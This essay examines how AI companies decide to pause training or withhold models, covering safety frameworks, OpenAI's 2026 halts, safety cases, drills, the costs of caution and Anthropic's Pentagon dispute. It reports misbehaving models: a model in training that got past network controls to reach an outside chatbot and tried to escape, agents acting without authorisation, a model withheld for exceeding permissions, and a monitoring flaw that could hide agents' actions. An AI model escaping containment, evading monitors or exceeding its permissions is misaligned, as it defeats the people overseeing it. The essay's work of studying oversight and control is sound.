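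Markets were a reason for the delay earlier. In June, three people involved in the discussions told The New York Times that OpenAI was leaning towards going public in 2027 because Altman insisted on a $1tn valuation and advisers worried about volatile technology shares, as The Decoder recounted in *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion*. Safety may have become a further reason since the attack on Hugging Face, but it can't explain why OpenAI was considering the delay before then.

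Whatever its motive for delaying its listing, OpenAI can now make some expensive decisions without a daily share price, and it does not have to list soon because it raised $122bn in March. Its investors may be less patient. SoftBank's shares fell 13% in a day on reports of the delay; it had expected to have put about $65bn into OpenAI by October. If OpenAI's next funding round includes a deadline for going public, its investors will have regained some of the leverage they had in 2024.

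## Deciding when to pause training or withhold a model

Staff and investors will accept an expensive halt more readily if the company has already told them what would cause one. The people who order the halt also need a rule written in advance, because they may have to decide when a launch date is set and a rival is close behind. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky argued that people inside a company would find it hard to release an unsafe system once the company had promised not to. Even if "safe" left a lot of room for judgement, he thought it would help to agree beforehand that certain evidence is not enough to call a system safe.

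### How a frontier safety framework works

Companies put their rules for pausing training or withholding a model in their frontier safety frameworks. A complete rule specifies a dangerous capability, a test for it, the safeguards that a model with that capability needs, and what the company will do if those safeguards are not ready. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares three early frameworks, all of which set conditions for halting development as well as release.

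*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two capability thresholds that OpenAI applies to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model has High capability if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical capability if it could open up new ones. High models need safeguards before release, while Critical models also need them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release them.

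Testers need to give a model enough attempts to find out the most it can do. Suppose a model becomes dangerous once it can break into a company's network one time in ten. If testers let such a model try 20 times, there is a 12% chance that it will fail every time (0.9^20) and they will wrongly conclude that it is harmless. If they let it try 100 times and classify it as dangerous if it succeeds at least five times, the chance of missing the danger is about 2%.

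Models can also change a lot between tests. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* points out that models' ability to learn from text in their prompts emerged fully over a fivefold increase in computing power. In 2023 Anthropic planned to test at every fourfold increase and OpenAI at every doubling, so OpenAI was more likely to notice such a change early. Frequent testing can start with cheap preliminary tests, as it does in METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for smaller developers.

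An invented company's complete rule for cyberattacks might look like this:

1. The rule covers any model that can break into a typical company's network without human help.
2. Testers who do not work on the model's training give it 100 attempts on simulated networks. They repeat the test whenever the computing power used in training has doubled, and again before employees start using the model. They first train the model not to refuse, and give it the best tools available. Five successes put it over the threshold, and so does a test that they cannot complete.
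3. A model over the threshold may train only on machines with no live internet access, behind two separate network barriers, with monitoring that staff have tested that month. Before release, it also needs safeguards that a hired team has failed to get around in 500 hours of trying.
4. If a training safeguard is missing, staff stop the run within an hour, lock away the weights and allow only safety tests. If a release safeguard is missing, the company withholds the model.
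5. The head of safety, the head of research and the chief scientist can each order a halt without the others' agreement.
6. The company tells the board's safety committee the same day, the government's AI testers within three days and the public within 30 days.
7. Training resumes once a team outside the research department has shown that the missing safeguard works and the safety committee has agreed in writing.
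8. The company may weaken the rule only 90 days after publishing the change, and never for a model that is already over the threshold.

The numbers are judgement calls, and a company with better evidence might choose others. The last item stops a company from changing a rule just as a model is about to break it. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, about a week before it launched the first model that had to meet the standard. The narrower standard may have been more realistic, but outsiders can't rely much on commitments that a company changes so close to a launch.

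### Binding and non-binding promises

Karnofsky preferred non-binding commitments because the future is too hard to predict, but he still saw some value in them. When profit conflicts with the good of humanity, a company that has made a promise is more likely to do the right thing.

Events in the summer of 2026 support his point about prediction. A rule written in 2023 would probably have covered a model that helps someone make a weapon, but hardly anyone would have thought to write one about a thousand test agents setting up a message board. A binding rule can also tie a company to a test that later turns out to be flawed. But a non-binding promise is easiest to drop when keeping it would be expensive, which is when the public needs it most.

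California has made these promises partly binding. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer has to publish a framework, and the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1m each time the developer violates it. For the hypothetical company that would earn $2bn from a dangerous release, $1m is 0.05% of the gain. A developer can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

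OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European law, and kept the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Anyone who wants to hold the company to a promise should check which of the two documents contains it.

A company can avoid part of the problem by binding itself to a procedure and leaving the details open. Under the sample rule, leaders may replace a bad test at any time, but they must announce any weakening of a safeguard 90 days in advance, which gives employees, legislators and the press time to object.

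### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy set out numbered AI Safety Levels, modelled on the levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. It made an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly enough to risk catastrophe.

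A second version of the policy, in October 2024, tied the safeguards more closely to specific capabilities. By May 2025 the policy sent high-risk cases to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of companies' policies. That month Anthropic first applied its third safety level, to Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. The safeguards were ready, so Anthropic launched the model without a pause. The prospect of having to withhold it had probably given staff a useful deadline.

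Version 3.0 dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It now relies more on a published roadmap of safety goals and on regular risk reports, in which it argues that the danger from its models is acceptable.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. A single company probably could not build some of the safeguards planned for stronger models, such as protection against the most capable states. If only careful developers stopped, the least careful ones would determine how fast AI development moved.

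These are serious reasons, but Anthropic already knew it had competitors when it made the pledge in 2023. The pledge also benefited the company. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that many recruits had joined because Anthropic was known for some responsible practice. Employees who came because of the promise to pause have lost part of their reason for joining. thezvi was right that Anthropic had abandoned a commitment, whether or not the change was wise.

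In August 2026 Anthropic pointed to a 186-page risk report and said it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI announced a pause a few days later. A long report gives critics more to examine than a yes-or-no threshold does, but Anthropic both writes the report and decides whether its argument is good enough.

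Anthropic has still slowed down since the pledge ended, most clearly by delaying a pretraining run for at least six weeks in November. But whether it slows down now depends more on what the company's leaders think at the time.

### Rules that depend on what rivals do

OpenAI's 2025 framework also allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises first to confirm that the risk has really changed, to announce publicly that it is relaxing its requirements, and to check that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall danger. It also promises to remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind has warned that its own measures may depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones. Anthropic's 2024 policy also allowed the company to lower its safeguards, provided it acknowledged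 the overall danger and pressed the American government to act.

Such exceptions make the most sense for misuse. If a terrorist can already get help from a rival's unprotected model, a second unprotected model adds little danger, and a company that stays careful loses customers for almost no public benefit.

Clauses that let a company relax its safeguards when a rival does make much less sense for loss of control, because each company's system can go wrong by itself. Suppose two companies each have an independent 0.1% chance of causing a disastrous accident. The total chance is just under 0.2%, and if one company stops, it falls to 0.1%. The same reasoning counts against Anthropic's condition about its lead. A company with no lead cannot delay the frontier by stopping, but it can still avoid causing an accident of its own. A better clause would let a company relax its safeguards against misuse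 when a rival does, but not those that keep its own models under control.

The company also judges whether its exception applies. If it were eager to relax its rules, it could cite Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on a general index, where it nearly matched GPT-6 Astra, even though such an index doesn't measure hacking ability or safeguards. American companies are usually only a few months apart, so Anthropic's remaining promise to delay will rarely apply unless the company counts a few months as a significant lead.

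### Who can stop a training run

A test result has no effect until it reaches someone who has the power to act on it. The result should preferably come from people who don't train the model, since the trainers have spent months trying to make the run succeed.

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that several senior managers review the safety of each frontier training run, with each able to veto the run. They would include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report. Managers in charge of a run would also answer for its safety in their performance reviews. A real veto would give the head of safety more power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which can only advise.

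Suppose any one of three reviewers can veto a training run, and each would catch 60% of dangerous runs. If they judged independently, all three would miss a dangerous run 6.4% of the time (0.4³), compared with 40% for a single reviewer. If each also wrongly vetoed 10% of safe runs, the company would hold up 27% of them (1 − 0.9³). In practice the reviewers read the same evidence and work for the same chief executive, so both figures would be closer to those for a single reviewer.

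The company also needs to tell its board first, then anyone the model may have harmed. OpenAI says it has informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

People are sometimes too slow to pause an AI agent's suspicious activity. Under the system OpenAI described in August, monitoring software aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of flagging such activity. For the most serious alerts, the staff on call are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. These two steps can take an hour, in which an agent can do a lot of damage, so OpenAI's September proposal adds an automatic pause if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time.

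### The halts of 2026

OpenAI made three decisions to stop or withhold something between July and September 2026.

| Decision | Trigger | What stopped | How long | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August pause | The attack on Hugging Face, and signs that Astra might have Critical cyber capability | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, and the largest planned run | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest run | Better isolation and monitoring, and more evidence of alignment |
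| September pause | A model in training reached the internet | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | At most 11 days, ending on 1 October | A confirmed repair and further attempts to break out |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour in internal tests | Release of that model | Still withheld on 18 November | Meeting OpenAI's safety standards |

An incident and a written rule both contributed to OpenAI's August pause. OpenAI first restricted its models immediately after the attack on Hugging Face, stopping research in which they could run code or use tools with internet access. On 7 August it concluded that Astra might have Critical cyber capability, which requires safeguards during development under the Preparedness Framework. The pause was the first time OpenAI had stopped any AI development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training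 for two weeks* (2026).

The pause covered only reinforcement learning on models intended for release, though some headlines suggested it was broader. OpenAI would let other suspended work resume once it met a standard, rather than on a set date. A halt with a fixed end date can expire before anyone has solved the problem. Amelia Glaese, the company's vice-president of research and safety, said that people could not proceed for "as long as it takes" to meet the requirements, Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reported. The largest run stayed on hold while the company tested its safeguards on smaller runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the company restarted that run ten days after announcing the pause.

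The September pause followed a smaller incident on 20 September, when a model in training was trying to answer a research question. It found a gap in OpenAI's network controls and used it to put questions to an outside chatbot. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, OpenAI's written safety case for the run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption proved false, so the company stopped the run and later paused the rest. Of the halts that year, this was the closest example of a written safety case working as intended.

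The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff were confused about whether to stop it. They stopped it about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, although the August standard allowed only 30 minutes. OpenAI also abandoned the model, which had tried to get out even though its training had already correctly penalised such behaviour.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began by its own count, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI counted from the day of the incident, but the wider pause began later, so it was probably a few days shorter. During the pause, teams of OpenAI's agents tried to break out of the research systems and found several ways to do it, including through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed these and said it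 had found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

Outsiders could not verify most of this. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research had reported flaws they found in a pilot review, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times.

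OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra without a public incident to prompt the decision. Beaumont reports in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". The decision shows that internal tests can stop a release before anyone outside the company gets hurt. It also shows a gap in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets thresholds for a model's capabilities and not for the behavioural tendencies that led OpenAI to withhold this one.

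A company could also set a threshold for behaviour. For example, it could refuse to release any model that goes beyond its instructions in more than one in 10,000 difficult tests. If OpenAI published its threshold in this form, outsiders could see whether the next model had improved or the company had loosened the threshold.

Anthropic's halts were more limited. Its August post on alignment and security disclosed that it had stopped outside organisations from running cyber evaluations on its models and had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. The first halt seems to have been a response to the intrusions during partners' tests, and neither seems to have happened because a model reached a capability threshold. Outside testers now have to meet Anthropic's new isolation and monitoring requirements.

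Incidents therefore did more than thresholds to cause the halts of 2026, which is a reason to write rules for incidents too. A company can't predict how a model will escape, but it can decide in advance how quickly to stop a run after an escape, who checks the fix and what evidence would justify restarting.

### Safety cases before training

After the September incident, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a full safety case, which engineers in other dangerous industries have long written, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

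Thresholds require a company to act once somebody has found a danger, whereas a safety case requires it to give positive reasons for going ahead. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough, and proposes safety cases as one way to do so.

In a simple safety case, a company might argue that a training run will not harm anyone outside the company because the model can't reach the internet and monitors would catch it if it did. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the model gets onto the internet and a 10% chance that the monitors miss it. If the two are independent, the chance of an unnoticed escape is 0.5%. But a model clever enough to escape may also be good at hiding from monitors. If the monitors would miss 40% of such models, the chance rises to 2%. Reviewers should ask whether one cause could defeat several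 safeguards at once. The flaw that METR and Redwood found in OpenAI's monitoring suggests that this worry is realistic.

OpenAI's guidelines cover how developers train, contain and monitor models. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists several of them:

- Developers check practice tasks for opportunities to cheat, using both AI agents and people.
- They track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level at which they stop the run.
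- They hide the model's step-by-step reasoning from the software that grades it, so the model doesn't learn to write reasoning that pleases the grader.
- They keep records of what agents did in storage that nobody can alter afterwards.

Under the guidelines, developers would also trace where a misaligned model's output has gone. Companies use models to write training data and to grade other models, so a fault in one model can spread to another that never misbehaved in its own tests.

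OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge at each level of capability. Engineers can test an aircraft part until it breaks and expect the next one to behave the same way, but nobody can do that with a model whose abilities change as it trains. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, so a company could follow them and still be careless about how employees use the finished model.

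The people who want a training run to go ahead will usually write its safety case, and they can leave out awkward evidence without outright lying. A company could pay a second team to write the case against going ahead. It could also list each assumption beside the test that would show it to be false, and stop the run automatically if any assumption fails its test. OpenAI had the right assumption written down on 20 September, but its automatic stop did not work.

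### From training to release

On 18 November, OpenAI published a fuller account of its safeguards for a model during research, use by employees and public release. During research, the company can't yet rely on the model to behave well, so it mainly uses isolation and monitoring. Later the model needs wider access to be useful, and OpenAI depends more on alignment and on controls built into the surrounding software.

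Employee use may be the most delicate stage. At this point, a model can reach much more of the internet, internal messages, code and parts of the company's infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It may still have habits nobody has noticed. OpenAI paused employees' use of one model and later restored limited access, IT Brief UK reported. In one incident, a command would have shut down every process it had permission to stop on part of the system, but it timed out before it could run. OpenAI said starting with limited access had let it find gaps its earlier tests had missed. That is a good argument for expanding access in small steps, and evidence that a model can pass a safety review and still be unsafe.

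Monitoring works better when a model writes down what it intends to do. OpenAI tests whether models do so, both during training and before release, because a model that cheats without mentioning it is much harder to catch. It has also built a "Control Room" that can cut off a research job's further output within 35 seconds of a stop order. It works on the machines that run the models, so research teams don't each need their own off switch. This addresses one of the two problems in September, but software can't remove the other, which was uncertainty about whether to give the order.

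### Rehearsing a decision

Companies can use drills to answer Karnofsky's questions in advance. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in 2023, included "safety drills" for emergencies. A drill at a fictional company might begin like this.

A hypothetical company has just finished a stage of training a new model. The model can do 80% of the work that the company's research engineers did last month. It exceeded its permissions in 3 of 1,000 tests, and its reasoning suggests that it often recognises when it is being tested. The company believes it is four months ahead of its nearest rival and has promised customers a new model in six weeks.

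If a model fails 3 of 1,000 tests and the company plans to give it 10,000 tasks a day, the company could expect about 30 failures daily, and more if the model behaves better when it recognises a test. The leaders should stop further training and keep the model out of ordinary research until they understand the failures. They should also write down the same day what would let them resume, before they have time to rationalise weaker conditions. They might require an explanation of the cause and 10,000 new tests without a failure. Even that result would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3 in 10,000, or three a day, so they would still need to isolate and monitor the model.

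A company that finds worrying behaviour in a model should tell its board's safety committee the same night. It should approach government testers, such as America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, within a day or two, even though its own staff are still unsure what happened, because officials can help more before the company has made up its mind. Rivals may be only months from the same problem, so the company should tell them what the behaviour was and how it found it, but not how it trained the model. It should also seek advice from a few people who know the technology and own no shares in the company.

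*Does the company adopt extreme security?* A model that can do most of the work of research engineers is worth stealing, so the company has to tighten security before it sees signs of theft. It could move the weights to isolated machines and cut the number of people with access from, say, 300 to 20. Research would slow down, and some of the 280 people who lost access would be angry. If the company hasn't prepared those machines in advance, the drill will show that it can't make these changes in a weekend.

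The company in the drill must decide what to do with a model that can do most human work. It could use the model to build a better one, study safety, repair software flaws or earn money. Building a better one would extend the company's lead fastest, but it would also let a model that breaks its limits help design its successor. OpenAI has said that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it can be done safely, and that the decision should also depend on "informed democratic choices", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. For now, the company should rule out using the model to build a better one.

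Safety research is the most tempting alternative, because a four-month lead is valuable only if the company uses it. But the model could sabotage that research or do it badly. The company could start with tasks whose results people can check, such as finding flaws in a test, and keep the model away from the systems that monitor it. The model could also repair software flaws, since engineers can review each repair before installing it. The company can delay selling the model, and the sales team should learn during the drill what it would have to tell customers.

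To test who is in charge, the organisers should run part of the drill at night, without warning, and tell the chief scientist not to answer the phone. They can time how long a harmless practice run takes to stop after the first alert. A drill of this kind at OpenAI in early September might have revealed that the automatic stop didn't work and that staff weren't sure whether to stop the run themselves. Leaders should also watch for anyone who proposes reinterpreting the threshold once the launch date comes up, because that person will probably do the same when the danger is real.

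## Paying for caution while staying competitive

A company that pauses training or holds back a model still has to pay its staff and chip suppliers, so it can afford caution only if the rest of its business does well. Success was the last item on Karnofsky's 2023 list. The argument for it is that a careful company can't do much good if it is far behind its competitors.

Some faults appear only in the strongest models. A company whose best model is six months behind its rivals' will find such a fault six months late, when millions of people may already be using a model that has it. Access to another company's model can partly make up for not having a frontier model. METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack without building one, but they needed OpenAI's permission.

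Safety work also needs money. Anthropic's operating expenses were $17.5bn in the third quarter of 2026, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). One per cent of that would give safety researchers $175m a quarter, which few charities could match.

Finally, a successful company has more influence. Rivals watch a competitor that takes their recruits and customers. Officials may consult a company whose models they use, though Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that they may also punish it.

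### How a race to the top works

Amodei calls the hoped-for effect on rivals a "race to the top", which his November essay describes mainly through recruitment. Anthropic becomes known for some responsible practice, and a candidate with several offers picks Anthropic because of it. Amodei then asks the candidate to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few candidates do, he says, the other companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect, and rivals can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

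He calls the practice "X" and gives no example there, so outsiders can't check how often this happens. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise X just to seem a good fit, leading a rival to overestimate how much X matters to recruits.

The mechanism also depends on the practice costing a rival less than losing the researchers who would leave without it. Suppose a practice would cost a rival $20m a year, and without it the rival would lose five researchers whose work is worth $6m a year each. Adopting the practice would leave the rival $10m a year better off. If the practice cost $3bn a year, the rival would have to be losing 500 such researchers just to break even by adopting it. A race to the top should therefore spread cheap practices much more easily than expensive ones.

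Events so far fit this fairly well. Anthropic published its frontier safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed three months later and Google DeepMind the next May. Anthropic's example doesn't fully explain this, because the British government was also asking companies for safety policies in autumn 2023. A framework also requires little of a company until a model crosses one of its thresholds. OpenAI quickly matched Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators, but both companies have fallen short of it, which thezvi attributes to the expense and annoyance of protecting trade secrets.

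No leading rival has copied Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which would require a founder to give up control of the board. Anthropic itself dropped its promise to pause training. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that the rest of the industry may not adopt similar safety measures, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

Amodei concedes "a real tension" in the strategy. A company at the front is better able to get others to follow its lead, but being there also speeds up the field.

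### What the accounts show

American rules require a share prospectus to include audited annual accounts. Quarterly accounts need no audit, and companies usually don't pay for one. OpenAI is still private, so its figures mostly come from leaks.

| Figure | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue in 2025 | $4.59bn | Annual accounts, which require an audit |
| Anthropic's revenue, January to September 2026 | $33.24bn | Interim accounts, normally unaudited |
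| Anthropic's revenue, July to September 2026 | $16.96bn | Interim accounts, normally unaudited |
| Anthropic's operating loss, July to September 2026 | $567m | Interim accounts, normally unaudited |
| Anthropic's cash, short-term investments and available credit on 30 September | $146.6bn | Interim figure, normally unaudited |
| Anthropic's spending commitments | $895.4bn | Company's own total, normally unaudited |
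| Money Anthropic raised in November | $107.3bn | Press report of the listing and a private sale of shares |
| OpenAI's revenue, January to March 2026 | About $5.7bn | Press report, unaudited |

The Anthropic figures come from Nolan, NPR, Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* and Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* cites The Information for OpenAI's revenue and its operating margin of about minus 122%. That margin would mean a loss of about $7bn in three months, so OpenAI needs its investors' help to pay for a delay.

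Anthropic's operating loss makes its business look weaker than it is. The quarter's costs included $2bn of non-cash charges for matching employees' charitable donations. Excluding those charges and share-based pay, Anthropic reported an adjusted operating margin of 15%, or about $2.5bn. But companies choose what to leave out of adjusted figures, and share-based pay is a real cost to shareholders.

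Companies also quote a run rate, which is usually recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Augment notes that this isn't a standard accounting measure and that some companies base it on orders instead. In May, Anthropic said its run rate had passed $47bn. That is consistent with its later accounts, which show revenue of $11.56bn from April to June, or about $46bn a year. Third-quarter revenue works out at $68bn a year. Neither annualized figure is a forecast, especially since quarterly growth fell from about 144% to 47%.

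### What a three-month delay costs

Suppose a company with an annual revenue run rate of $65bn, close to Anthropic's, has finished a model that it expects to add 20% to revenue. The model would bring in $13bn a year, so holding it back for three months would cost about $3.25bn in sales. That is about 2% of the cash and credit Anthropic had at the end of September, before it raised another $107.3bn.

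The company also keeps its existing sales, so the delay makes it no poorer than before. It gets into trouble if it has already promised to spend the extra money it expected from the new model. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business, about $3.1bn a month for computing power once all of it is available, which Anthropic expected in December. Those payments, due whether or not a new model is on sale, alone come to about $37bn a year, more than half of Anthropic's revenue at the third quarter's rate.

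Customers may also leave permanently during the delay. If they take 2% of revenue, the company loses another $1.3bn a year, which would equal the cost of the delay itself after two and a half years. The loss could be larger at Anthropic, whose existing customers have been raising their spending about ninefold in a year, though that growth is unlikely to last. Competition is already reducing Anthropic's revenue. Price cuts and discounts took off about $600m between the second and third quarters, and one fund manager quoted in Business Standard's *Anthropic's Q3 revenue jumps to $16.8 billion ahead of planned IPO* expected prices to fall further.

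Shareholders may lose far more on paper than the company loses in sales. Anthropic was worth almost $2tn when it listed, so a 1% fall in its share price would cost shareholders nearly $20bn. The company loses no cash from such a fall unless it needs to sell more shares, but employees and investors become less patient.

Caution could also bring gains that offset this cost. If it won the company enough trust to raise revenue by 1%, the company would earn an extra $650m a year. The tests might also prevent a disaster. For a company worth $2tn, a delay costing $3.25bn is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of ruin by 0.16 percentage points. If the disaster would do $10tn of damage, a cut of about 0.03 points would justify the same cost for society as a whole. If the actual cut falls between those two figures, the delay benefits the public but loses the company money.

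Insurance could close some of that gap by charging careless companies more. But Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026).

### The dispute with the Pentagon

Several of the sacrifices Anthropic says it has made are hard to verify, because only the company knows what it would otherwise have sold. Its refusal of the Pentagon's terms in February 2026 is much better documented.

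Anthropic was willing to do military work. It says that in June 2024 it became the first frontier company to deploy models on the government's classified networks. In July 2025 it and three other American companies signed defence contracts worth up to $200m each, according to *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress by Harris and Cho.

MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that the Pentagon then asked to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic wanted two exceptions. It would not allow Claude to run fully autonomous weapons, because it thought current models were too unreliable and would endanger American troops and civilians. It also would not allow mass surveillance of Americans, which it considered a violation of fundamental rights. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later gave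 a conflicting account, complaining of wider restrictions on battlefield management and weapons development.

On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, announced that he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Anthropic replied that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position on the two uses. Hegseth made the formal decision on 3 March, under two laws.

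The designation bars defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon, but not in their other work. Amodei (2026) stressed this limit in *Where things stand with the Department of War* and said the vast majority of customers were unaffected.

The Pentagon found other suppliers, and by 1 May it had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on classified systems. Fortune (2026) reported that in June the Pentagon claimed to have moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. That month the Commerce Department also imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and lifted them 18 days later.

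Anthropic sued over both designations. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck one down as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for publicly expressing its views.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains why the two courts disagreed. The law in the California case requires a bad motive, and Anthropic had none. The majority in Washington held that the second law does not, so Hegseth's decision only had to be reasonable. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said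 a possible operation would break its terms of use. The judges accepted the Pentagon's fear that a model might refuse to help during an operation and that people could die as a result.

That fear is serious, since a commander can't pause a battle to argue with a supplier. But the evidence for it was weak, because Anthropic had since resolved the refusals and the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the model after deployment. The court thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Every developer trains its own models, so the same reasoning could apply to any company that sets limits on their use.

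Seventeen former national security officials made a similar point when they urged the full appeals court to reconsider. They wrote that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if "any safeguard [the Department of Defense] dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation."

Anthropic asked for that rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed it on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The request was still pending in late November. The day after Anthropic's listing, Michael said on television that the company was "definitely" still a risk (Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Meanwhile,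 contractors who use Claude in defence work risk breaching their contracts.

### Whether the refusal cost sales, and whether safety wins them

The full $200m contract would have been only 0.6% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The greater danger was scaring off other customers. Anthropic's prospectus says they may still delay or cancel purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

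A loss of that kind doesn't show in the totals. Anthropic's revenue rose from about $4.7bn in the first quarter, when the dispute broke out, to $11.56bn in the second and $16.96bn in the third. The number of customers who had spent at least $100,000 over the previous year rose from about 950 to 11,900 between September 2025 and September 2026. Sales might have grown faster without the dispute, and Anthropic has not disclosed how many contractors dropped Claude. But nobody could have known on 27 February that the business would grow this much. Anthropic accepted a risk that looked serious at the time, which is good evidence that it will give something up on principle.

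Harris and Cho report that the government's actions made contractors cautious but also led to a surge in public use of Claude. The surge is weak evidence that safety attracts customers. Some of those people may have admired the refusal, while others may have disliked the administration or just heard of Claude for the first time. The growth in business customers is even weaker evidence, because companies also choose a model for its price and coding ability.

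Businesses have reason to pay for some kinds of safety. A bank will pay more for a model that keeps its records private and doesn't invent figures. It has much less reason to pay more for a model that is harder to use to start a pandemic, because it gets nearly all of that protection even if only other customers pay for it. A company that markets its models as safe may therefore earn more for their reliability but nothing for its most important precautions.

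To learn more about whether caution affects sales, an AI company could ask the customers it won and lost to rank their reasons, then publish the results. It could also report whether sales rose after it announced a precaution in a month with no new model or price cut. No frontier company seems to have published anything like this.

### When competition becomes an excuse

A company can justify almost anything by saying that it must stay at the frontier. If it is behind, it can say that it has to release quickly to catch up. If it is ahead, it can say that a less careful rival will set the standards unless it keeps its lead. If it is level, it can say that a single delay could decide the race. The argument never supports slowing down, and it can be used to justify weakening a safeguard as easily as taking money from an unattractive investor.

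The same reasoning also leads people to start more competing companies. OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to Google. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they wanted to do better, and Sutskever later left OpenAI to start his own company. Each group could say that another careful developer made the world safer, and each time the competition for chips, staff and money grew.

Suppose four companies each have a 0.1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, for a total of about 0.4%. A fifth, more careful company enters with a 0.05% chance. It has to persuade the others to cut their risk by an eighth to bring the total back to where it was. If the extra competition makes the others hurry and raises their risk by a tenth, they then have to cut it by about a fifth. The newcomer would lower the total if it replaced a careless rival, but so far newcomers have mostly added to the number of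 companies.

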